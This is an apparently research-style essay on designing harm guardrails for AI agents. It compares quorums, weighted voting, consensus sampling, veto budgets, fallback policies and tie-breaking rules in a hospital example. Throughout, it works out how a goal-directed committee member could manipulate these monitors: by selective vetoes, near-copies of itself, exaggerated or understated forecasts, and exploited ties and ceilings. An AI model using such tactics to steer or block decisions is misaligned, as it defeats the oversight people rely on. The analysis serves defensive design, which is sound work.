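Safeguards that each hold a veto can refuse more harmless prompts when stacked than they do separately. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defences for language models one at a time, and 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one defence. When all seven ran together, they refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no defence refused alone. On another sample, the figure rose from 90% to 99.5%. Two of the defences alter the prompt or its context, so others then judge altered material. A quorum wouldn't help much here unless each defence judged the original prompt separately. Five of the seven didn't reduce successful attacks when used alone.

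A goal-directed member can also exploit honest errors. If one of the six members objects to everything and the quorum is two, a safe action is blocked whenever any of the other five objects by mistake. If each of those five mistakenly objects to 2% of safe actions, about 10% of safe actions are blocked. The goal-directed member can't choose which ones unless it can predict the others' mistakes.

Several goal-directed members are a greater problem. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) contrasts a traditional model of bad data, in which a share of the data comes at random from a bad source, with an adversarial one, in which someone looks at the clean data and then picks which points to replace. If three faulty members each object to 1% of safe actions, independently, all three will object to the same safe action one time in a million. If the three share a goal, they can all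 object to the one action that affects it. Requiring three objections to block an action would therefore almost never let independent faults block a safe one, but it would not stop three members with a shared goal from doing so.

### Copies of one theory

In a Bayesian system, a false warning can meet a quorum without independent support, because the list of theories can contain near-copies of the same theory. Proposition 4.5 even allows exact duplicates. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a copy of theory 5 with 15 irrelevant bits has a weight of about 0.0000015, which is enough for a veto if α is one in a million. There are 32,768 such copies, one for each way to fill in the bits. Together they weigh no more than theory 5 does, but they would outnumber all the other theories if the quorum counted each theory equally.

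Splitting has the opposite effect on the credible set. Suppose theory 4, with a weight of 0.10, is four slightly different versions of one honest theory, each with a weight of 0.025. With α at 0.04, none of the four is in the set, so their shared warning doesn't count.

Adding up the weights of the objecting theories, instead of counting the theories, solves both problems. For example, the system could block an action if the theories that object to it have a combined weight of at least 8%. If copies of theory 5 only split its original weight, they would still total 5% and could not block the action, while the four versions of theory 4 would total 10% and could. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) applies the same principle to a weighted median, which stays within bounds as long as the corrupted values carry less than half the total weight, however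 many there are.

A weight quorum can keep the guarantee of Proposition 4.5. If the required weight is below δ times the prior on the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory can meet the quorum on its own. Any false theory of the same weight can also meet it alone, so the quorum protects the hospital from copies but leaves it with the same choice it faced over α.

Trained networks can also be near-copies of each other if they learned from the same data. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines an extreme case, reading off a language model's answer at several points along a single chain of reasoning. These readings share most of the reasoning behind them, so they tend to be wrong together, and their agreement shows only that the model hasn't changed its answer.

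Separate models can do better. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policy given to four AI judges without changing its meaning, then checked when they changed their verdicts on clear-cut cases. In every pair of judges, both changed their verdicts on less than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. This suggests that a majority vote could help against accidental errors, but it doesn't show that the judges would fail on different cases if they had learned the same goal.

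### How industrial plants count votes

Engineers face the same choice when they design automatic shutdown systems for industrial plants. In a *one-out-of-two* arrangement, either sensor can stop the process, while in a *two-out-of-three* arrangement, two sensors have to agree. In general, a k-out-of-n system still stops a real danger after n − k sensors have failed, and it withstands k − 1 false signals. Lundteigen and Rausand give this rule in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, and it matches the table for eleven members.

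Suppose each sensor loses the ability to detect danger at a rate of d per year, and nobody notices until the next test, T years after the last one. Each sensor also gives false signals at a rate of s per year, and a repair takes r years. A share β of the failures has a common cause that affects all the sensors at once. The formulas in Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, then give:

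| | One out of two | Two out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a real danger | ((1 − β)dT)²/3 + βdT/2 | ((1 − β)dT)² + βdT/2 |
| Spurious shutdowns per year | 2s | 6((1 − β)s)²r + βs |

*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the international standard's longer formulas for missed dangers. In these formulas, the two arrangements differ by the same factor of three when failures are independent.

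Take a d of 0.02, so that a sensor goes blind once in 50 years, with yearly tests, one false signal per sensor every 20 years and one-day repairs. The results are:

| Arrangement | Dangers missed, independent faults | Spurious shutdowns, independent faults | Dangers missed, 5% common cause | Spurious shutdowns, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | one in 20 years | 1 in 100 | one in 20 years |
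| One out of two | 1 in 7,500 | one in 10 years | about 1 in 1,600 | one in 10 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 2,500 | one in 24,000 years | about 1 in 1,200 | one in 390 years |

If faults are independent, two-out-of-three voting misses three times as many dangers as one-out-of-two voting but causes less than 1/2,000 as many spurious shutdowns. The tradeoff still looks favorable when faults can share a common cause.

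Engineers have good reason to want fewer spurious shutdowns. Ye warns that these shutdowns erode operators' trust until someone bypasses the system, and that every restart is another chance for human error. Lundteigen and Rausand add that a spurious activation can itself be a hazard, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving. The IEC 61511 standard requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious shutdowns for each safety function.

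The trade-off assumes that all the sensors measure the same pressure and that any working sensor will therefore detect a dangerous rise. A harm guardrail meets neither assumption because it relies on theories, and all but one of the honest theories can miss a fault.

The formulas also assume that sensors fail at random. If someone controls one of the three sensors and keeps it silent during a real emergency, both of the others must work, and the chance of missing the danger rises from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 50, even with independent faults. If the controlled sensor constantly signals danger instead, a false signal from either of the others shuts down the plant, which happens once in ten years rather than once in 24,000 years. Someone who controls one sensor can't shut down the plant at will, but can remove most of the benefit of voting.

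### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling applies a similar idea to the answers themselves. In the algorithm of Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, several models each assign probabilities to possible outputs, and the designers choose a number s of models that they assume to be safe, without knowing which ones. In each round, the system picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then accepts the output with probability

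(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give this output) / (average of all their probabilities)

If the system accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. The guarantee covers any set of unsafe outputs, even if nobody has defined it:

probability of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

The method doesn't need a majority of safe models. If s is 1, a single safe model is enough, but Kalai and colleagues note that an adversary can then force the system to abstain. In that case the lowest probability decides, so any model can veto an output by giving it zero probability.

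Suppose two honest models are choosing among the hospital's five backup products, and each would recommend P with a probability of 60% and each of the other four with 10%. A third model, which aims to get T installed, always recommends T.

| Result | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P, as a share of the answers given | 0% | 55% |
| Q, R and S together | 0% | 27% |
| T | 100% | 18% |
| Chance that a round produces no answer | 90% | 45% |

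When s is 1, the third model has the same selective veto as theory 5, and the system recommends T or nothing. When s is 2, the model can't eliminate P, but it still raises T's share from 10% to 18% and makes nearly half the rounds fail.

The method of Kalai and colleagues can limit abstention only if a majority of the models are safe and their outputs overlap. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. That limit is 35% after ten rounds and under 1% after 44, but the risk bound rises from ten times the safe models' risk to 44 times. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) said the method suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause. If a safe model fails 5% of the time, ten rounds give a nearly worthless bound of 50%.

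In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. The system never returned one of those pictures for any of 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, but by the algorithm's formula the third source still makes half of all rounds fail. Different language models may overlap very little, especially in long answers, so the system could abstain most of the time even if all of them were honest. The method is better suited to short answers from a fixed list.

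*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes these refusals with a version of consensus sampling that never abstains. After R failed rounds, it returns a candidate it had rejected, chosen by how much probability the models gave it. In simulations with adversarial models, ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72% to 83% of cases. With the new version, the share of responses from safe models rose from 20% to 83% when safe models were in the majority, and from 1% to 68% when the unsafe ones colluded.

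However, these shares count every abstention as a failure. The remaining responses came from unsafe models, and their share also rose according to the same figures, from about 8% to 17% with a safe majority and from about 16% to 32% under collusion. That might be acceptable for a chatbot, but in a harm guardrail, a rule that never abstains would let actions through when the members agree least.

### Averaging the worst forecasts

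*k-of-N* robust optimisation is a softer alternative to a quorum. It draws N models at random according to their weight and averages the k worst results. This is an ordinary average when k equals N, and it approaches the worst case when k is 1 and N is large. For large N, the result is the average over the most pessimistic k/N share of the weight.

The more weight the hospital averages over, the further theory 5 has to exaggerate:

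| Most pessimistic share of weight in the average | Forecast theory 5 needs in order to block |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | just over 1% |
| 10% | about 1.9% |
| 25% | about 4.6% |
| 50% | about 9.1% |
| 100% | about 18% |

Theory 5 keeps its veto even when the system averages over 100% of the weight, but it has to make larger claims, which harmless installations refute much sooner. Adding copies of the theory doesn't help it, because theories are drawn in proportion to their weight. The drawback is that a correct warning of a small risk no longer counts. If theory 5 is right and the risk is 5%, the system blocks the update when it averages over the worst 10% of the weight, but not when it averages over the worst half.

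In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) used the method to make agents careful in unfamiliar situations. In one task, an agent earns 1 point for naming a handwritten digit correctly, or a guaranteed quarter of a point for an action that amounts to asking for help. When the images showed clothes instead of digits, an agent using a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. Agents that averaged the worst predictions of many networks became more cautious as k/N fell. The networks disagreed only because they hadn't been trained on clothes, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method resists a network that exaggerates.

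### Veto budgets

The hospital could also limit how often each member can block an action on its own, for example to ten times a year. After that, the member's objection would count only if another member agreed. Unlike a loss of posterior weight, this limit applies even if nobody ever learns whether the warning was true. Theory 5 would use up its ten blocks for the year by blocking the same update ten times.

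There is a mathematical reason to want such a limit. In one model, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options while an adversary sets their rewards and risks of catastrophe. For each choice, the learner either acts or runs a check, which reveals the reward and risk but earns nothing. It estimates how often each choice needs checking, and these estimates may be too high but are never too low. If they add up to at most H times the correct total, and one option is always safe, then both the learner's losses and its checks can shrink as a share of all decisions.

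The number of checks over T decisions grows roughly as H × T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, a million decisions would involve about 100,000 checks if H is 1 and 500,000 if H is 5. If H is 10, the formula allows a check on every decision.

The result allows wild exaggeration about any one decision, as long as the total exaggeration stays bounded. But it assumes this bound, and a goal-directed member has no reason to respect it. A veto budget would enforce a similar bound, provided copies of a theory share one budget.

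But a bounded total doesn't protect any particular decision. Theory 5 could cast no vetoes all year until the one decision that affects its objective. One veto would stop the agent from copying the access log before the server overwrites it. Theory 5 would need four to get backup product T installed, because with three it could block only P, Q and R, and the system would install S. In general, a budget of B vetoes lets a member pick any of the B + 1 most useful safe options.

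A small veto budget also restricts theories that don't exaggerate harm. If only theory 4 captures a certain fault, and that fault makes twelve updates dangerous in one year, a budget of ten vetoes lets two of them through. An agent pursuing a dangerous plan could use up the budget faster by proposing ten slightly different versions, and the eleventh would go ahead. The hospital could prevent this by counting vetoes of all versions of the same plan as one. But if it treated the five backup products as versions of one purchase, theory 5 could block P, Q, R and S with a single veto.

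## Which fallback and tie-breaking rules leave least to gain from blocking?

Even a budget of one veto is worth using if theory 5 likes what happens next, and the designers decide what happens next.

### What happens after a block

Blocking helps Theory 5 most when the system moves on to the next option, which is how Theory 5 got backup product T installed. The hospital could instead end the purchase at the first block and keep its old software until staff have reviewed the whole list. Theory 5 would then accept P. But honest false alarms, which blocked 11% of safe actions in the earlier example with six members, would also end purchases. If the agent could move on instead, false alarms at that rate would block all five products only about once in 50,000 purchases, assuming independent errors.

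With an urgent security update, there may be no other product to move on to. Suppose theory 5 wants attackers to get into the server, and they have a 2% chance of doing so in each month that it stays unpatched. A single false alarm then gives them the following chances over a year:

| What the system does after the block | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| Cuts the server off from the internet | 2.4% |
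| Updates one of 20 wards each day | 1.3% |
| Asks an engineer, and drops the update after three days without an answer | 2.3% |
| Asks an engineer, and installs the update after three days without an answer | 0.2% |

These figures assume that cutting the server off reduces the attackers' chances to a tenth, that they can get in through any ward still waiting for the update, and that the engineer approves the update on the third day nine times in ten and otherwise never answers.

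Cutting the server off is a fixed safe policy, which the designers choose in advance. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested such a policy on language models that steered a simulated car around obstacles. One guardrail could only stop the car, while another had learned to steer it out of danger. The stopping guardrail had the fewest crashes, but only because it ended the simulation before they happened, and the car reached its goal no more often than with no guardrail. The steering guardrail did best at getting the car to its goal safely.

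Adding a steering policy to the first guardrail didn't help much, because that guardrail predicted only whether the next move would cause a crash. By the time it intervened, a crash was often unavoidable. A fallback therefore has to start early enough to work, which means designing it together with the forecasts that trigger it. Even the better guardrail overestimated its fallback, catching only 56% of the moves that the fallback couldn't recover from.

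None of these guardrails had a member with its own goal. Under a fixed policy, such a member can replace a blocked action with only one alternative, but it knows in advance what that alternative is. If theory 5 had the goal of stopping outside clinics from reading patient records, and the policy was to cut the server off, it would have a reason to raise a false alarm. The policy should therefore expire quickly unless a person renews it.

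Falling back to a smaller version of the action reduces what theory 5 can gain by blocking, since much of the action still happens. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the guardrail sends a blocked action back with a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised one. Theory 5 could block revisions until the agent proposed one that theory 5 favors. The hospital can prevent much of this by accepting only revisions that do part of the original job, such as the same update on fewer wards. Blocking could then still shrink the plan, but it couldn't replace it with a different one.

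Of the rules in the table, asking a person to answer by a deadline leaves theory 5 the least to gain, but only if the system installs the update when nobody answers. Otherwise, theory 5 gains whenever the engineer is too busy to answer. Installing by default is risky when a warning is true. If an update has a 20% chance of causing an outage and one question in ten goes unanswered, the hospital still faces a 2% chance of an outage. That risk may be acceptable when waiting is also dangerous, but not when the action could cause a catastrophe.

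### Counting inaction as an option

Doctors often have to treat waiting as a choice with its own risks. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) gives the example of a patient at risk of an illness. The doctor can either keep the patient under surveillance or treat them aggressively. Surveillance avoids the side effects of aggressive treatment but may let the illness develop, so the doctor needs to know how large both harms are.

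The hospital could similarly count a break-in as harm alongside an outage, and ask each theory about both installing the update and waiting a month. Suppose it gets these forecasts:

| | Theories 1 to 4 | Theory 5 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Wait a month | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Extra risk from installing | −1.9 points | +1.1 points | +1.1 points |

If the system compares the highest forecasts for each option, it installs the update, because the figure is 1.1% for installing and 2% for waiting. To block the update, theory 5 would have to forecast more than 2%, or more than about 22% if the alternative were to wait a year. Counting the harm from waiting therefore helps most when delay is very harmful. When waiting is harmless, as with sorting old files, the system needs some margin in favour of acting, or it would never do anything. Theory 5 then only has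 to forecast harm above that margin to block the action.

The comparison also lets theory 5 distort the forecast of harm from waiting. Suppose another update has a 15% chance of causing an outage, and the honest theories forecast that correctly. If theory 5 forecasts a 100% chance of harm from waiting, the system installs the update as the safer choice. Under the original rule, theory 5 could not have made the system take an action that was too risky according to the true theory.

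*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a similar weakness in agents that judge their damage against what would happen if they did nothing. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define an equivalent for every task.

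The hospital can limit the damage by also refusing any action whose highest forecast is above, say, 5%. Theory 5 could still block the first update by forecasting just over 2%, but it could no longer get the update with a 15% risk approved.

Another method is to calculate the extra risk within each theory and install the update only if no theory forecasts more risk from installing than from waiting. Theory 5 can't get a dangerous action approved this way, because the true theory would still show that the action is riskier than waiting. But theory 5 can easily block the update by forecasting an accurate 0.1% for installing and a false 0% for waiting. The other theories' 2% forecasts for waiting would no longer prevent this. Comparing the highest forecasts, with an upper limit, is therefore better when delay is harmful.

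Understating the danger of waiting carries some risk for theory 5, because the system then waits and observes what happens. If theory 5 gave a break-in a 0% chance, a single one would rule it out. But under the honest theories, 98% of months should pass without a break-in, and each of those months raises theory 5's weight relative to theirs by about 2%. Overstating the danger carries less risk, because the system then acts and never learns what waiting would have led to.

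### Choosing the less risky of two options

In the exploding bandit, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every arm, but a hospital can't always stop like that. Suppose the records server is about to fail, and the system has to move the records to server A or B tonight. The honest forecasts all put the chance of an outage at 0.2% with A and 3% with B, but theory 5 favors B.

The *maximin* rule picks the option with the least bad worst case, which here means the lower of the two highest forecasts. *Minimax regret* looks at how far each option falls short of the best one. An option's regret under a theory is its extra risk compared with the option that the theory considers safest, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Theory 5 could try two ways of getting B:

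| | Risk with A | Risk with B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest theories | 0.2% | 3% | 0 points | 2.8 points |
| Theory 5, exaggerating both risks | 100% | 99% | 1 point | 0 points |
| Theory 5, exaggerating only A's risk | 100% | 3% | 97 points | 0 points |

If theory 5 exaggerates both risks, maximin picks B because theory 5 puts B's risk at 99% and A's at 100%. That one-point difference decides the choice, whatever the other theories forecast. Minimax regret picks A, because A's largest regret is 1 point and B's is 2.8. But if theory 5 exaggerates only A's risk, both rules pick B.

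Theory 5 can also block A with small exaggerations. Under maximin, it could report 3.1% for A and 3% for B. Under minimax regret, it needs a gap of more than 2.8 points, so it could report 3.1% for A and 0.2% for B. The second report is riskier for theory 5, because the system will use B and may find that 0.2% was too low.

A forced choice can also be much more dangerous than a veto. Under either rule, theory 5 could get B chosen by reporting a 100% chance of an outage for A and 0% for B, even if B's actual chance were 90% and every honest theory reported that.

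Minimax regret has a further weakness. The choice between two options can depend on a third that the system would never pick. Suppose two honest theories disagree about three other servers:

| Server | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4.5% | 2% |
| Y | 1% | 4% |
| Z | 10% | 0% |

With all three options available, the largest regrets are 3.5 points for X, 4 for Y and 9 for Z, so the system picks X. Without Z, the largest regrets are 3.5 for X and 2 for Y, so it picks Y. Theory 5 could therefore get Y by vetoing Z, without any false forecast about X or Y. Maximin picks Y either way. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) has a similar example, in which a player is indifferent between three of four actions until one of the three becomes unavailable, and then prefers one of the remaining two. According to an axiom in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), adding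 options can't change the choice among the old ones if no new option beats all the old ones under any theory. But theory 5 is one of the theories, so it can make a new option matter by forecasting that the new option is the safest.

When forecasts are honest, minimax regret may still do slightly better on average than minimising the worst cost. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) compared the two rules on problems with two scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with the worst-cost rule. This small advantage doesn't justify relying on minimax regret to stop a member that can choose its forecasts.

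### Breaking ties

A ceiling on forecasts does little when one member can block an option just by forecasting harm above a fixed limit, but it can help in a forced choice. With a ceiling of 5%, theory 5's forecasts of 100% for A and 99% for B both count as 5%, so A and B tie. The system can break the tie by comparing the next-worst forecasts, 0.2% for A and 3% for B, and so pick A.

An honest forecast for B under Theory 5 can defeat this. If the reported forecasts are 100% for A and 3% for B, A scores 5% and B scores 3%, so there is no tie and the system picks B. This doesn't depend on knowing the ceiling, so the hospital wouldn't gain much by keeping the ceiling secret.

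The tie-break works only if B's score reaches the ceiling whatever theory 5 forecasts. If the honest theories gave B a 90% risk, for example, B would score 5% and tie with A, and the next-worst forecasts would favour A. The ceiling therefore stops theory 5 from getting the most dangerous options chosen, but not an option with a risk just under 5%. A ceiling of 2% would have stopped it from getting B chosen even with B's risk at 3%.

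This protection works only if more than one honest theory predicts the danger. Suppose only theory 4 gives B a 90% risk, while theories 1 to 3 give it 0.1%. Theory 5 reports 100% for A and 0% for B. Both servers score 5%, but the next-worst forecasts are 0.2% for A and 0.1% for B, so the system picks B, the dangerous server. Lowering the ceiling makes such ties more common. If every choice ended in a tie, the system would in effect ignore the highest forecast for each option, as a quorum of two does.

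Ties can also let a harmful action through. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 guardrail clips probabilities very close to 0 or 1 before comparing log-odds. Suppose it clips them at 99%, and the Predictor forecasts a 99.9% chance of harm if the system releases an answer and 99% if it withholds it. Without clipping, the log-odds differ by about 2.3, enough to block the answer if the limit is 2.3. Clipping lowers the 99.9% to 99%, so the difference becomes zero and the system releases the answer.

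### Random choices

The simplest tie-break is to flip a coin. If theory 5's exaggerated forecasts create a tie between A and B, the coin picks B half the time, and the average risk rises from 0.2% to 1.6%. Comparing the next-worst forecasts would have picked A every time. A coin is more useful when the clipped forecasts leave nothing to compare, because the result is unpredictable and theory 5's forecasts can't change it. But the system has to keep the first result. If a new alarm from theory 5 could trigger another flip each time the coin picked A, the chance of getting B within five flips would be 97%.

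Minimax regret can itself call for a random choice. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when there are two options and the theories disagree about which is better, the rule always randomises if it is allowed to. For A and B, the formula is

chance of choosing B = (B's largest advantage) / (A's largest advantage + B's largest advantage)

The honest theories give A its largest advantage, 2.8 points. When theory 5 exaggerates both risks, B's largest advantage is 1 point, so B has a 26% chance of being picked. When theory 5 exaggerates only A's risk, B's largest advantage is 97 points and its chance is 97%. In the first case, randomising reduces the largest expected regret from 1 point to about 0.74. But it also rewards theory 5's exaggeration, which would otherwise have failed because the system would have picked A.

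*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) shows that a different random rule is best for making a decision when up to k experts on a panel may lie. The rule discards the k highest and k lowest reports, then follows one of the remaining experts at random. The paper judges rules by regret, measured against someone who knows how the honest experts' information relates to the truth. Worst-case loss wouldn't distinguish between rules, because every rule does badly if no expert knows anything.

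Suppose eleven members each report which server is riskier, and two lie to get B chosen. If the nine honest members all say that B is riskier, the rule discards both lies and always picks A. If the honest members split six to three, the lies raise B's chance from 33% to 43%. The liars can shift the odds but can't decide the result alone. The proof assumes that honest experts are equally accurate and that liars are a limited share of the panel. The first assumption may not hold for a harm guardrail. Like a quorum, the rule also discards a lone true warning.

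### Criteria fixed in advance

Designers can also set the rules for choosing between forecasts before they see any. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require explicit, audited criteria for every selection made outside the Predictor, including tie-breaking. One reason is that a forecast can affect whether it comes true. If a hospital system announces that a medicine will probably run out, wards may stockpile it until it does, but the supply may last if the system announces that there is plenty. Either forecast would be accurate once released, so the system has to choose between them. The permitted criteria include accuracy on fixed data and a lower predicted probability of harm.

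This requirement makes it harder to hide a preference in the software that makes the choice. But it doesn't protect the hospital from theory 5's distorted forecasts, because a rule that prefers the lower predicted harm depends on them. Maximin with a 5% ceiling is explicit and easy to audit, but those forecasts can still lead it to select B.

A tie-breaking criterion that ignores the forecasts is harder to manipulate. For example, the hospital could break ties in favour of the server that staff can switch back from faster. Theory 5's forecasts can't change which server that is, but they can affect whether there is a tie. If the criterion favours B, exaggerating both risks creates a tie that B wins. If it favours A, exaggerating only A's risk avoids the tie.

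Explicit criteria let auditors rerun a choice with each member left out in turn. Here, the choice changes from B to A only when theory 5 is left out. As with a lone veto, this doesn't prove that theory 5's forecast is dishonest.

The system can run this test before it acts and send any choice that depends on a single member to an engineer. Lu and Bengio list human review as one possible response to a doubtful action, along with extra controls and a request for a revised plan. If the engineer doesn't answer by the deadline, the system can use the server that staff have already named as the emergency default. A false alarm from theory 5 would then cause a short delay, and it would lead to B only if the engineer chose B or staff had named B as the default. The main drawback is that the system would ignore a true warning about the default server if only one member gave it and the engineer didn't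 answer in time.
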